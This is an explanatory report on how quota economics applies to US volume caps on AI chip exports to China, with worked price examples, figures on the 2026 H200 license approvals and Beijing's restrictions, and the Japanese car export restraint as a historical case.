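# What quota economics predicts about volume caps on advanced AI chip exports

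## How does a quota work, and what is being capped?

A quota, or volume cap, is a legal limit on how much of a good firms may trade. Governments have set quotas on textiles, sugar, steel, cars and rare-earth minerals, and economists have argued for decades about who profits from them. Since January 2026, the United States has also capped sales of certain advanced AI chips to China at half the volume American customers have received. Because the chip cap is so new, the older quotas offer more evidence on how a cap affects prices, buyers' choice of product, stockpiling and the growth of rival producers.

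### The chips

An AI accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor built to train and run AI models in data centers. It carries out huge numbers of simple calculations at once, and AI models consist mostly of such calculations. The examples in *What you need to know about AI chips*, a primer from the research group Epoch AI, include Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell chips, Google's TPU and Amazon's Trainium. AMD sells competing chips, and Huawei and Cambricon design their own in China. Nvidia's H200, a late Hopper chip, and AMD's MI325X come up constantly in the export debate.

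The companies that design these chips mostly do not make them. According to IAPS's *How AI Chips Are Made*, a leading design takes a year or longer, after which the designer sends files describing the chip's physical layout to a separate factory. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes nearly all of these chips. The chips also need high-bandwidth memory, a fast, specialized kind that is in short supply, according to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026). Design is concentrated too, with Nvidia's chips making up over 60% of the world's AI computing capacity by Epoch AI's count in January 2026.

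The United States can restrict chips made in Taiwan because its rules cover foreign-made chips produced with American equipment. Its stated reasons are mainly military. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that licenses exports, imposed the first controls in October 2022, arguing that China was using such technology in ways contrary to US national security (BIS 2022). When BIS tightened the rules a year later, CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, described the aim as limiting China's ability to use large AI systems to develop weapons of mass destruction and advanced conventional weapons. BIS's own concerns ranged from missile guidance to cyberattacks. The other motive is to keep a general lead in AI. The lead in hardware is large. Epoch AI's *AI chips* puts the American share of AI computing power since 2022 at 72% and China's at about 10%,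 including the chips China makes itself.

A regulator who wants to restrict powerful chips needs a measure of power. The American one is total processing performance, or TPP, which BIS defines in its *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025):

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak speed, in trillions of multiply-accumulate operations per second. Each operation multiplies two numbers and adds a third (D = A × B + C). The TPP formula multiplies by 2 because the industry counts this as two operations. Bit length is the number of binary digits in the longer of the two numbers being multiplied. A chip that performs 150 trillion of these operations per second on 16-bit numbers has a TPP of 2 × 150 × 16 = 4,800, as does one that performs 300 trillion on 8-bit numbers. If a chip's TPP differs by bit length,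 the highest value counts.

A data-center chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more falls into the most tightly controlled class. The H200 and the MI325X are well above that threshold but under 21,000. That is the ceiling for the chip exports to China that BIS agreed in January 2026 to review case by case.

TPP is calculated from a chip's specifications and doesn't account for how fast the chip can fetch data from memory, so the January 2026 rule sets a separate limit on memory bandwidth. Epoch AI, which converts all chips into equivalents of Nvidia's H100, warns in *AI Chip Sales* that its measure also relies on specifications, which can differ from real performance. A cap can limit either the number of chips or their total computing power. For a single chip model, the two are equivalent, since half the chips have half the total TPP. Across several models they differ, because 600,000 powerful chips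 provide more computing power than 600,000 weaker ones.

### One market, with and without a cap

Suppose that Chinese buyers' yearly demand for one model of chip follows the line

P = 50 − Q/40

where P is the price in thousands of dollars and Q the quantity in thousands of chips. At $50,000 nobody buys. Every $1,000 off the price brings in orders for another 40,000 chips. Suppose also that many competing sellers stand ready to supply any number of chips at $20,000 each, which covers their costs and an ordinary profit. The price is then $20,000, and buyers take 1,200,000 chips.

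These numbers are invented, though the scale is realistic. Epoch AI estimates that the H100 and H200 sold for roughly $22,000 to $30,000 in 2025. Reuters reported that American officials approved 879,000 chips for Chinese companies in six months, while requests totaled more than 3.4 million (*US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China*, AsiaOne, 2026). Few of the approved chips seem to have shipped.

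Now the exporting government allows only 600,000 chips through. Buyers bid up the price until demand falls to that number, which on this demand line happens at 50 − 600/40 = 35, or $35,000. Each chip still costs $20,000 to supply, so the gap is $15,000. Multiplied by the 600,000 chips sold, that gives a **quota rent** of $9 billion. Whoever receives the rent gets it because the law made chips scarce, not because they made a better or cheaper chip.

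The cap also prevents 600,000 sales. The buyers who dropped out valued the chips at between $20,000 and $35,000 each, on average $7,500 more than they cost to supply. The cap therefore eliminates $4.5 billion in gains from trade, which no one receives.

Buyers bear both amounts. The cap reduces the difference between what the chips are worth to them and what they pay from $18 billion to $4.5 billion. They also spend less in total, $21 billion instead of $24 billion, because the volume halves while the price rises by only three quarters.

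A cap of 1,500,000 chips would have had none of these effects, because buyers wanted only 1,200,000. A cap is **binding** when it is below the quantity that firms would trade without it. Whether it binds depends on demand as much as on the size of the cap, so a cap that looks severe can have no effect if demand has fallen, and a generous one can start to bind when demand rises sharply.

The **shadow price** of a cap is the value of one more unit of permitted volume to whoever holds it. With 600,000 chips allowed, the shadow price is $15,000, because the holder of one extra permit could buy a chip for $20,000 and sell it for $35,000. If permits could be traded freely, one would cost about that much. A cap that does not bind has a shadow price of zero.

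| Chips allowed | Price | Shadow price | Quota rent | Lost gains from trade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,500,000 | $20,000 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| 900,000 | $27,500 | $7,500 | $6.75 billion | $1.125 billion |
| 600,000 | $35,000 | $15,000 | $9 billion | $4.5 billion |
| 300,000 | $42,500 | $22,500 | $6.75 billion | $10.125 billion |
| 0 (a ban) | no sales | $30,000 | $0 | $18 billion |

As the cap tightens to 600,000 chips in this market, total rent rises because the increase in each permit's value outweighs the fall in the number of permits. Below that, total rent falls because too few permits remain for their higher value to offset the loss. The lost gains from trade grow at an increasing rate as the cap tightens, because each further cut removes a chip that a buyer valued more than the last one removed. A complete ban eliminates all the gains from trade and leaves no legal rent.

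### The same result from a fee

Suppose the government replaces the cap with a $15,000 charge on each exported chip. Sellers still need $20,000 per chip, so buyers pay $35,000, at which price they want 600,000 chips. The price, the quantity and the $4.5 billion of lost gains are all the same as under the cap.

The fee sends the $9 billion to the exporting country's treasury, while under the cap it goes to whoever holds the permits to ship. If officials give the permits to the chip sellers, the sellers keep the rent. If officials auction them to competing bidders, the bids rise to about $15,000 per chip and the treasury gets the money. Macmillan's *Export Quotas*, a textbook chapter, similarly explains that the exporting country as a whole does equally well under a quota or an export tax, but under a quota firms keep the money that the tax would have raised for the government.

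The economist James Anderson, in *Quotas, Trade*, calls full equivalence between a quota and a tariff "one very special case". Chips fit that case poorly because it requires competition among sellers, and Nvidia has few serious rivals. Epoch AI estimates that a Blackwell B200 costs about $6,400 to produce and sells for several times as much. In *More on the Equivalence of Tariffs and Quotas* (1968), Jagdish Bhagwati showed for monopolies in general that a quota and a tariff have different effects when a single seller already holds the price far above cost.

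The match also relies on demand staying where it was. Imagine a boom that makes every chip worth $10,000 more to its buyer, so that the line becomes P = 60 − Q/40. Under the cap, sales stay at 600,000, the price jumps to $45,000 and the rent swells to $15 billion. Under the $15,000 fee the price stays at $35,000 and sales climb to a million. Anderson counts the swings under a quota as a cost, since it would be more efficient to trade more in the years when buyers want the good most. A government that is trying to limit computing power may see it the other way round. The cap gives it a quantity it can rely on, and the fee lets 400,000 more chips through in exactly the year when buyers are keenest. With AI chips this is no remote possibility, since the computing power sold worldwide each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, by Epoch AI's estimate. (The American cap is a share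 of US sales, so it grows when American purchases do.)

### Who runs the limit

Economists sort quotas by which government administers them. Under an import quota, the importing country limits and licenses imports, while under an export quota, the exporting country limits exports. A voluntary export restraint (VER) is an export quota that the exporting country runs at the importing country's request.

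Suranovic points out in *International Trade Theory and Policy* that exporting governments typically offered voluntary export restraints (VERs) under pressure, to appease an importing country that might otherwise have imposed something worse. One example was Japan's restraint on car exports in the early 1980s. The largest set of VERs was the Multifibre Arrangement on textiles and clothing, which, according to Anderson, affected about 10% of the value of rich countries' trade before it lapsed in 2005. By then VERs in general were in decline, and members of the World Trade Organization had agreed in the 1994 trade agreement not to introduce new ones.

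In the worked example, any of these arrangements would result in 600,000 chips at $35,000 each, but the government that issues the permits decides who initially gets the $9 billion in rent. A VER typically leaves the rent with the foreign exporters, which Anderson sees as part of the appeal, since the money compensates them for lost market access. The American chip cap is an export quota rather than a VER because Washington limited its own exporters without a request from Beijing.

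### Protection and denial

Most of the quotas in the economic literature protected producers in the importing country. American carmakers wanted fewer Japanese cars on the market, and higher prices for American car buyers were an unwanted side effect. Some quotas have other purposes. OPEC's members limit oil exports to keep the world price up. China defended its quotas on industrial minerals by saying that its own industries needed the material. Governments have also used quotas to punish other countries. Anderson's example is the US sugar quota, which let in sugar from the high-cost Philippines and shut out low-cost Cuba.

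The chip cap is closest to that last use, but it goes further, because the aim is for the buyer to have less of the good. In its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), BIS wrote that the conditions on sales to China should ensure that the destination's computing capabilities do not exceed those of the United States. An economist would usually count the $4.5 billion of lost gains in the worked market as waste, but an official who wants China to have less computing power would count the 600,000-chip reduction in sales as the benefit and ask what it cost. In this market it cost the exporting country nothing, because its sellers were only covering their costs on the lost sales. If they hold the permits, they gain $9 billion. This result would not hold for real chips, because sellers earn large margins on them and lose those margins with every forgone sale.

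BIS also wanted to protect the domestic chip supply. An exporter must certify that sales to China will not delay American orders or take factory capacity away from chips for American users. The worked example leaves this concern out because it assumes sellers can make any number of chips at $20,000 each. When factories are full, a chip kept from China goes to another customer, so the cost of sending it to China is what that customer would have paid.

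A cap that rations chips by price is also an imprecise way to block particular uses. Buyers who value a chip at less than $35,000 drop out, while those with the most valuable uses stay and pay more. If the users Washington fears can outbid the rest, a cap alone will not keep chips from them. BIS bars military users under separate conditions.

A cap meant to deny chips to a country still protects that country's own producers. If a Chinese-made chip does the same work as an import but costs $30,000 to supply, no one would buy it while the import sells for $20,000, but it would find buyers if the cap raised the import's price to $35,000.

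## Which volume caps have been set on AI chips, and have they limited sales?

The United States has issued volume caps for AI chips twice. BIS withdrew the January 2025 caps before anyone had to comply with them. The January 2026 cap is in force, but Nvidia's sales of H200s to China have stayed far below it. For most of 2026, the most likely reason is that Beijing would not let Chinese companies buy the chips.

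### The AI Diffusion Rule

In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, BIS published its Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. It sorted countries into three groups. The United States and 18 allies, including Japan, Britain, Germany and Taiwan, faced no limit on quantity. About two dozen countries under American arms embargoes, including China and Russia, stayed under a near-total ban. All other countries, more than 100 of them, including India, Poland and Saudi Arabia, faced a cap.

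Each capped country had an allocation of 790 million TPP through 2027, enough for roughly 50,000 H100s at about 15,800 TPP each. Because BIS counted computing power rather than chips, the same allocation would have covered only about 22,000 of Nvidia's newer B200s, which have a TPP of 36,000. A government that signed a security agreement with Washington could double its allocation.

The allocation did not cap all of a country's chip imports. A company could order up to 26.9 million TPP a year, about 1,700 H100s, without a license, and BIS did not count these small orders against the country's total. Thirty companies ordering that much would have brought in 51,000 H100s in one year, more than the country's three-year allocation.

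Large cloud companies had a separate limit. A company based in the United States or one of the 18 allies could apply to BIS for approval as a trusted operator, which would let it build data centers in capped countries without drawing on their allocations. But it could place no more than 25% of its total AI computing outside the uncapped group, and no more than 7% in any single capped country. A company with the equivalent of two million H100s could still have put 140,000 in one country, nearly three times the national allocation. BIS set its 2026 cap as a share too.

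Companies were due to comply from May 15, 2025, but on May 13 BIS, by then under the Trump administration, announced that it was rescinding the rule and would not enforce it. No country reached its allocation, so the rule offers no evidence about how a cap affects sales. Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official who oversees BIS, told Congress in July 2026 that the rule was not "worth replacing", Shepardson and Freifeld reported for Reuters.

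### Half of what American customers have received

The cap now in force covers only China and Macau. Under the January 15, 2026 rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), a chip qualifies for case-by-case review only if its TPP is below 21,000 and its total memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200 is well below both limits, with a TPP of about 15,800 and bandwidth of about 4,800. The MI325X is just below them, at about 20,900 and 6,000, and Nvidia's B200 exceeds both. The chip must also have been on sale in the United States when BIS published the rule, which excludes any new chip designed only for the Chinese market.

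An exporter must then show that the total TPP of the product going to China and Macau will be no more than 50% of the total TPP of the same product shipped to customers in the United States for use there. In effect, this sets a separate cap on units for each product. The count runs from the product's first commercial shipment in the United States to the date of the license application.

Because each product is counted separately, American purchases of Blackwell chips don't raise the ceiling on H200 sales to China. That ceiling depends on the running total of H200s sold in the United States. American purchases of AI computing are growing fast, but buyers have moved on to newer chips, so the H200 total has almost stopped rising. A seller could raise the ceiling only by persuading American customers to buy more of the older chip, and every two sold to them would allow one more to be sold to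 China.

The exporter must also certify that American customers will not lose out. This condition could limit sales more than the 50% cap does, because it covers American orders for all of the exporter's advanced chips, not only the H200. *Unpacking the H200 Export Policy* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, calls the condition "impossible to credibly meet". The H200 uses the same TSMC manufacturing process and packaging as Nvidia's better Blackwell chips, and TSMC's chief executive had said advanced capacity was about three times short of demand. Suppliers of high-bandwidth memory had also sold out their production through 2026.

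A chip already in a warehouse passes this test more easily than one that hasn't been made yet. Nvidia was holding around 500,000 H200s, most of them built for Chinese customers, according to a Financial Times report summarized in Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*. If BIS enforced the certificate strictly, it might in practice limit H200 sales to about that number.

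Every shipment must also be tested in the United States before export. A US-based independent lab with no financial stake in the deal has to confirm the chips' specifications, though it may test a sample from each batch. Chips made in Taiwan therefore travel to China through the United States, where Washington can collect its 25% payment. BIS may disqualify a lab at any time and for any reason, and any exporter using that lab loses access to case-by-case review until it finds another. Officials could therefore slow the trade considerably without changing the cap.

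The cap is less binding than an ordinary quota. An application without the required certification goes back to a presumption of denial, under which BIS normally refuses the application but can still approve it. CNAS describes the rule as "a statement of current policy, rather than a hard constraint", because the administration can rewrite it or approve exports above the threshold at any time.

### How many chips is that?

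The rule doesn't state the cap as a number of chips, so analysts have to estimate it. CNAS starts from Epoch AI's estimate that Nvidia had sold 4.3 million Hopper chips by the end of 2025. It estimates that two million of these were H200s, which reached customers only in the second quarter of 2024. It assumes that 85% of the H200s, or 1.7 million, went to American customers. Half of that gives a cap of 850,000 chips.

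Both assumptions are rough. If Nvidia had sold 1.5 million H200s, the ceiling would be about 640,000, and if it had sold 2.5 million, about 1,060,000. The 85% figure is the weaker assumption, because CNAS derived it from America's share of AI computing outside China in early 2025, and H200 buyers may have been distributed differently. Public information is consistent with a ceiling anywhere between 600,000 and a million. Nvidia and BIS have the actual figure, since the exporter has to report its American shipments with each application.

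AMD's ceiling is much smaller. CNAS, again using Epoch AI's data, estimates that AMD had sold enough MI325Xs to equal the computing power of 97,000 H200s. The same arithmetic (85% of that, then half) gives a ceiling of about 41,000 H200-equivalents. On paper, one MI325X has the computing power of about 1.3 H200s, so the ceiling is roughly 31,000 MI325Xs. The ceilings for the two products add up to about 890,000 H200-equivalents, more than twice what CNAS expected Chinese factories to produce in 2026.

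Older and weaker chips, including the H100, also meet the rule's technical limits. CNAS calculates that China could import the equivalent of 2.3 million H200s if the administration licensed all of them. CNAS expected the administration to license only the two models on which Washington collects its payment, and the licensing record so far matches that expectation.

### What BIS approved

Decisions on chip export licenses are normally confidential, but on November 19, 2026, House Foreign Affairs Committee chairman Brian Mast used his legal authority to publish them. The committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) calls the release the most detailed disclosure in the history of the export control law. Between December 2025 and May 2026, companies applied to sell 3,444,160 H200s and MI325Xs to China, and BIS approved 879,868 of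 them across 21 applications, according to J News Network's *House panel releases records* (2026). The figures come from a BIS summary dated May 11.

The requests almost certainly overstate demand. Applications don't commit anyone to buy, more than one supplier may apply to serve the same customer, and sellers who expect officials to cut the number have a reason to ask for more. But even if only a quarter of the requests were serious, they would total about 861,000 chips, close to the entire combined ceiling that CNAS estimated. Chinese buyers left to themselves would probably have reached the cap.

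EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) lists the approvals for the best-known buyers:

| Buyer | Nvidia chips approved | AMD chips approved |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | 75,000 | – |
| ByteDance | 75,000 | 75,000 |
| Tencent | 75,000 | 75,000 |
| Baidu | 43,000 | – |
| BYD | 4,000 | – |
| DiDi | – | 75,000 |
| Kuaishou | – | 75,000 |
| Total for these buyers | 272,000 | 300,000 |

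(The AMD chips for ByteDance and Tencent were for wholly owned subsidiaries.)

Seven of these nine approvals are for exactly 75,000 chips. An e-commerce group, a taxi-hailing company and a video app are unlikely to have all needed the same number, so officials probably set a limit of 75,000 for each pair of seller and buyer, although the rule contains no such limit. J News Network notes that Nvidia had applied in December 2025 to send 445,000 H200s to Tencent alone, about six times the 75,000 approved for Tencent.

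The approvals total 879,868 chips, close to CNAS's combined ceiling of 890,000 H200-equivalents. That looks like a coincidence, because the cap applies to each product separately and the approvals are split between the two companies very differently from their separate ceilings.

The approvals left Nvidia well below its ceiling of 850,000 chips. The buyers in the table account for 272,000 H200s. Even if the other 307,868 approved chips were all Nvidia's, its total would be about 580,000, roughly two-thirds of the ceiling.

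BIS approved far more AMD chips than the cap seems to allow. The 300,000 chips in the table are nearly ten times the roughly 31,000 that CNAS's figures imply, and a single license for 75,000 would exceed the limit. For the cap to allow 300,000 MI325Xs, AMD would have to have shipped 600,000 to American customers, but CNAS's figures imply about 62,000. The sales estimate could be wrong, but a tenfold error seems unlikely. BIS may apply the 50% test when chips ship rather than when it grants a license, in which case most of the approved AMD chips could never be delivered. Or officials may have used their discretion to approve more. Either way, the 50% figure did not determine how many AMD chips BIS licensed.

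BIS kept approving sales after May. In July it cleared the server maker Maginfra and a unit of the telecoms company ZTE to buy H200s, and a subsidiary of the software company Kingsoft to buy AMD chips, Forkast reported. Blackwell chips remained off limits.

### Beijing's limits

Sales needed China's permission as well as Washington's approval. In January 2026, within days of the new rule, Chinese customs authorities reportedly told shipping agents that H200s could not enter the country. Officials also told Chinese technology companies not to buy them "unless necessary", while discussing exemptions for research and universities. Beijing published no formal ban. CNAS compares this to China's fertilizer controls of 2021, when customs inspections took the place of a written rule and officials could tighten or loosen them from week to week.

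On February 24, a Commerce Department enforcement official told Congress that Nvidia had yet to sell a single H200 to China, according to Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026). At that point, slow American licensing and Beijing's instructions could have explained the lack of sales equally well. Shepardson and Freifeld write that by May the Commerce Department had cleared around 10 Chinese firms to buy H200s, but Nvidia had still delivered none. The BIS tables of May 11 mark the licenses "Approved, not shipped", so slow licensing could no longer explain the lack of sales.

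Every purchase also needed case-by-case approval from the National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency, according to Tom's Hardware. In trade economics, this is an import quota run through licenses, but unusually, nobody outside the Chinese government knows its size. H200 sales were therefore subject to both an American and a Chinese quota, and the smaller one would set the volume.

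Beijing began to relent in July. *Game-changer?* (Feng, 2026) reported on July 9 that the government planned to let selected companies, including Alibaba, buy limited numbers of H200s. The government had also told ByteDance and the AI developer DeepSeek to expect approvals, though each company would have to explain why a Chinese chip would not meet its needs. Analysts in the article saw the change as a way to ease a shortage of computing power for training AI models while domestic chipmakers caught up.

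On July 14, Kessler told Congress that H200 shipments had begun but were "very few". *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals* (Quaggin, 2026) notes that this count included Hong Kong as well as the mainland, so chips were not piling up in Hong Kong either. In the weeks before August 19, ByteDance and Tencent each received about 10,000 chips. Beijing wanted most of the remaining licensed chips to stay off the mainland and steered buyers toward Hong Kong, which Tom's Hardware points out does not have the electricity to run them. Companies have less reason to buy chips that must go somewhere without enough power, so this condition probably held sales down too.

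### From revenue to chips

Sales picked up in the autumn. In the quarter that ended on October 25, 2026, Nvidia took in $2.4 billion from Hopper chips that Washington had licensed for China, only about 2% of the $107.6 billion in data-center revenue it reported for that quarter. The $2.4 billion is the best figure available for judging whether the cap mattered.

A fair guess is that the $2.4 billion in revenue represents roughly 60,000 to 110,000 H200s, depending on the price. At the $22,000 to $30,000 that Epoch AI estimates for Hopper chips in 2025, it would buy 80,000 to 109,000. If scarcity in China pushed the price up to $40,000, it would buy 60,000, and fewer if the revenue includes networking equipment or other hardware sold with the chips. The 20,000 chips that ByteDance and Tencent had received by mid-August would account for only $440 million to $600 million of the revenue at 2025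 prices, so most of the sales came later, or went to other buyers or to Hong Kong.

The trade then stopped. Nvidia's November 17 forecast assumed no revenue from data-center computing chips in China for the following quarter, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). A forecast can leave out uncertain sales as a precaution, but Nvidia confirmed the halt a few days later in its response to the committee's release: "despite receiving some licenses, we have since stopped shipping H200s to China", as J News Network quotes it. Nvidia gave no reason for stopping.

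### Which limit was binding?

The figures for the H200 line up like this:

| Limit or quantity | H200s |
|---|---|
| Ceiling under the 50% cap (CNAS estimate) | about 850,000 |
| Nvidia's stock in August 2026 (Tom's Hardware, citing the Financial Times) | about 500,000 |
| Nvidia chips approved by May 11, 2026 | 272,000 to 580,000 |
| Nvidia chips sold in the quarter to October 25, 2026 | 60,000 to 110,000 |

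The 50% cap was not binding, so its shadow price was zero. Nvidia's busiest quarter used somewhere between 7% and 13% of the ceiling, and earlier sales were too small to change this conclusion. Even if CNAS has overestimated the ceiling by half, Nvidia never came near it.

The licenses were not the main constraint either, at least after the spring. They did limit what Nvidia could sell, and the 75,000-chip limit would have mattered to Tencent if Tencent had been free to use it. But sales through October were well under half of even the lowest estimate of Nvidia's approvals. A per-company limit can still constrain one buyer while others leave theirs unused, so a large customer with Beijing's permission might have reached 75,000 chips. However, the two recorded deliveries were only about 10,000 chips each.

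The remaining explanation is that Beijing held back sales, and the timing supports this. In May, Chinese companies had American approvals but had received no chips. Beijing eased its stance in July and chips began to arrive within weeks, although the American cap did not change over the summer. Chinese companies had also requested large numbers of chips, and two of the country's largest technology companies took deliveries soon after Beijing allowed it. These facts fit poorly with the other possible explanations, that buyers had lost interest in a chip first sold in 2024 or disliked the American requirement to disclose who will use the chips remotely.

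The cause of the November halt is less clear. The cap and the licenses both had room left, so neither can have forced it on its own. The public record does not show whether China tightened its restrictions again, the US added a condition, or Nvidia decided that the sales were not worth the political trouble.

AMD's case could turn out differently because it would reach its ceiling after about 31,000 deliveries, fewer than half the chips in one of its standard licenses. If BIS does apply the 50% test at the point of shipment, the American cap is most likely to bind for AMD, so the effects that quota economics predicts should be looked for there first.

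For now, the high prices and shortages that Chinese buyers face are weak evidence about the effect of the 50% cap, because they come from the American ban on better chips and Beijing's own restrictions. The cap would start to limit Nvidia's sales only if Beijing allowed many more imports. That could happen quickly, judging by the applications. Tencent's original request alone would have used up more than half of the cap.

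Congress may add another limit first. The AI OVERWATCH Act, which the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed 42 to 2 in January 2026, would give Congress 30 days to block individual chip licenses by joint resolution. Forkast reported that senators had added it to their version of the annual defense bill by July. Because the president can veto a joint resolution, the act might delay licenses more often than it stopped them. It would not change the 50% figure. The Washington Sun reported that, as of December 3, lawmakers were still considering stricter chip controls for the bill and seeking President Trump's approval.

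## Who captured the rents from past quotas?

In a competitive market, the quota rent generally goes to whoever holds the right to trade. In the worked example with 600,000 chips, that right was worth $15,000 per chip, and a government that gives permits away forgoes that money. If there are few buyers or sellers, someone without a permit may be able to bargain for part of the permit's value, and rivals outside the cap can profit from the higher price.

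### Four ways to hand out a quota

Governments have most often left the permits with exporters. Feenstra (1995) writes in *Estimating the Effects of Trade Policy* that foreign exporters earned the rents on nearly all American quotas, because they could charge more for the goods they were still allowed to ship.

If importers get the permits instead, the rent stays in the buying country. The United States limited oil imports from 1959 to 1973 and gave the import rights to American refiners for free. Foreign crude was cheaper than American crude, so the rights were valuable even to inland refiners that couldn't practically use foreign oil. These refiners collected the rent by swapping their rights with coastal refiners, at a value of about $1.25 a barrel in the late 1960s.

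A government can also auction the permits, as Australia and New Zealand did with some import quotas in the 1980s. Competing bidders should offer nearly the full rent. But the economist Kala Krishna showed in *The Case of the Vanishing Revenues* (1990) that an importing country's auction can raise nothing when one foreign company makes the good. That company can raise its price until buyers want only the permitted quantity. An importer then gains nothing by holding a permit and won't pay for one.

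Under first come, first served, customs officers let goods in until the quota is full. Traders compete to be early by paying for faster shipping or keeping goods in warehouses near the port until the quota opens. If a place in the quota is worth $15,000, a trader will spend up to $15,000 to get it, so traders may spend most of the rent on storage and freight.

### The Japanese car restraint

Japan's limit on car exports to the United States is the best-studied case of exporters holding the permits. Japanese exports had reached 1.82 million cars in 1980, nearly three times their level in the early 1970s (Atsumi 2017, *A review of Japanese voluntary export restraint (VER) on automobiles*). American carmakers were losing billions of dollars. Ford and the United Auto Workers union asked the federal International Trade Commission for protection, but it voted three to two against them, finding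 that the recession had done more harm than imports (Nelson 1996, *The Political Economy of U.S. Automobile Protection*).

A Senate bill of February 1981 would have cut imports of Japanese cars to their 1978–79 average, about 1.48 million on Atsumi's export figures. The Reagan administration wanted to protect the industry without giving up its public commitment to free trade, so it hoped Japan would limit exports on its own. Nelson describes an awkward period in which Japanese officials kept asking what number would be acceptable and American officials declined to name one.

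In April 1981, Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) announced a limit of 1.68 million cars for the year to March 1982, 7.7% below the previous period. Utility vehicles and exports to Puerto Rico had separate limits, which brought the total to 1,832,500. The second year's limit was to be 1.68 million plus 16.5% of any growth in the American market. The restraint was to end no later than March 1984.

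The restraint lasted 13 years. MITI kept the limit at 1.68 million cars for three years and raised it to 1.85 million for the fourth. In March 1985, President Reagan announced that the United States was no longer asking for a restraint. MITI continued it anyway, at 2.3 million, and lowered the limit to 1.65 million before ending the program in March 1994. The limit covered only cars shipped from Japan, not those that Japanese companies built in the United States (Bureau of Labor Statistics 2007). By the late 1980s, exports were well below the limit.

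MITI also decided how much each company could ship. It based the first allocations on exports in 1979 and 1980 and checked shipments every month, according to Toyota's *U.S. Sales Structure Strengthened amid Voluntary Restraints*. This favored companies that were already large in the American market. When MITI raised the total in 1985, it gave the smaller exporters much bigger percentage increases. The allocations below, in thousands of cars, come from Jameson, Johnston and Risen, in *Japan Quotas Draw Mixed Reviews*:

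| Company | Year to March 1985 | Year to March 1986 |
|---|---|---|
| Toyota | 552 | 617 |
| Nissan | 487 | 545 |
| Honda | 372 | 427 |
| Mazda | 173 | 228 |
| Mitsubishi | 123 | 194 |
| Subaru | 76 | 108 |
| Isuzu | 50 | 120 |
| Suzuki | 17 | 61 |
| Total | 1,850 | 2,300 |

American companies also had a stake in this division. Chrysler sold Mitsubishi cars under its own brands, and General Motors did the same with cars from Isuzu and Suzuki. Cars for these two companies made up 157,000, or 35%, of the 450,000 added in 1985. The Los Angeles Times (1986) reported that Daihatsu, which wanted to start exporting to the United States, got no allocation.

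### How much more did buyers pay?

Comparing car prices before and after 1981 would overstate the rent, because inflation was high and the cars changed. Feenstra used a hedonic regression, which estimates how much of a car's price reflects features such as weight, size and horsepower. To separate the restraint's effect from everything else that raised Japanese vehicle prices, he compared cars with small Japanese trucks, which faced a 25% tariff but no limit on numbers. He assumed that, apart from the trade barriers, the prices of cars and trucks of a given quality would have risen by the same percentage, and he attributed any further rise in car prices to the restraint.

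By this method, the restraint added $434 to the price of a Japanese car in 1981 and $1,096 in 1984. These figures exclude the effect of better cars, which accounted for about half of the total price rise from 1980 to 1985. The 1981 estimate has a standard error of $250, so the true effect that year could have been close to zero. The 1984 estimate is much more certain. Multiplying it by 1.85 million cars gives a rent of about $2 billion a year, the same figure Nelson takes from an earlier study.

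Steven Berry, James Levinsohn and Ariel Pakes modeled the whole American car market in their 1995 paper, in *Voluntary Export Restraints on Automobiles*, and in the final version of 1999. Their data covered 2,217 combinations of car model and year from 1971 to 1990. They estimated how buyers trade off price against features such as size, power and fuel economy, and used this to work out how much each carmaker could gain by changing its prices. Then they calculated the tax on each Japanese car that would have produced the prices buyers actually paid. That implicit tax is an estimate of the shadow price of the cap.

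Rysman (2009) reproduces their results in *Structural Econometrics in Industrial Organization*. Import years run from April to March, and the limit here includes utility vehicles and Puerto Rico.

| Year | Imports above or below the limit | Implicit tax per car | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1981 | +813 | −$85 | $187 |
| 1982 | −1,302 | −$22 | $228 |
| 1983 | +19,194 | $1 | $248 |
| 1984 | +15,250 | $403 | $245 |
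| 1985 | +99,407 | $361 | $303 |
| 1986 | +12,707 | $675 | $307 |
| 1987 | −128,617 | $1,558 | $353 |
| 1988 | −390,696 | $1,490 | $379 |
| 1989 | −490,080 | $1,277 | $458 |
| 1990 | −594,172 | $1,063 | $469 |

Oddly, the model shows no effect on prices in the first three years, when Japanese companies filled the limit almost exactly, and the largest effect in the late 1980s, when they fell hundreds of thousands of cars short of it.

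Berry and colleagues have a reasonable explanation for the early years. Demand was weak, with the prime interest rate at almost 19% in 1981, and Japanese companies might not have sold more cars even without a limit. But MITI based allocations at least loosely on market share, so a company that left part of its allocation unused risked getting a smaller one when demand recovered. That gave it a reason to ship cars it could barely sell.

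The later years are harder to explain. Some companies may have reached their own allocations while others left theirs unfilled. The model's estimate of the restraint's effect may also include an effect of the exchange rate. The yen rose steeply against the dollar after 1985, which made Japanese cars more expensive to sell in America, yet in the model exchange rates had almost no influence on costs. Berry and colleagues call that result somewhat surprising. If it is wrong, some of the $1,558 for 1987 is due to the strong yen rather than the restraint.

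Other evidence also points to 1983 and 1984 as the years when the cap mattered most. Pinelopi Goldberg, using a different model of the car market, found a price effect of about $1,000 in both years and none in 1985 or 1986, according to Feenstra. Dealers were also short of cars. The Los Angeles Times' *GM, Chrysler to Get at Least One-Third of Increased Exports* reported that Toyota and Nissan had abnormally low stocks, equal to about 20 days of sales. For 1984, Feenstra's estimate is $1,096 and that of Berry and colleagues is $403, but the margins of error overlap. The rent that year was probably between $750 million and $2 billion.

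### Who came out ahead?

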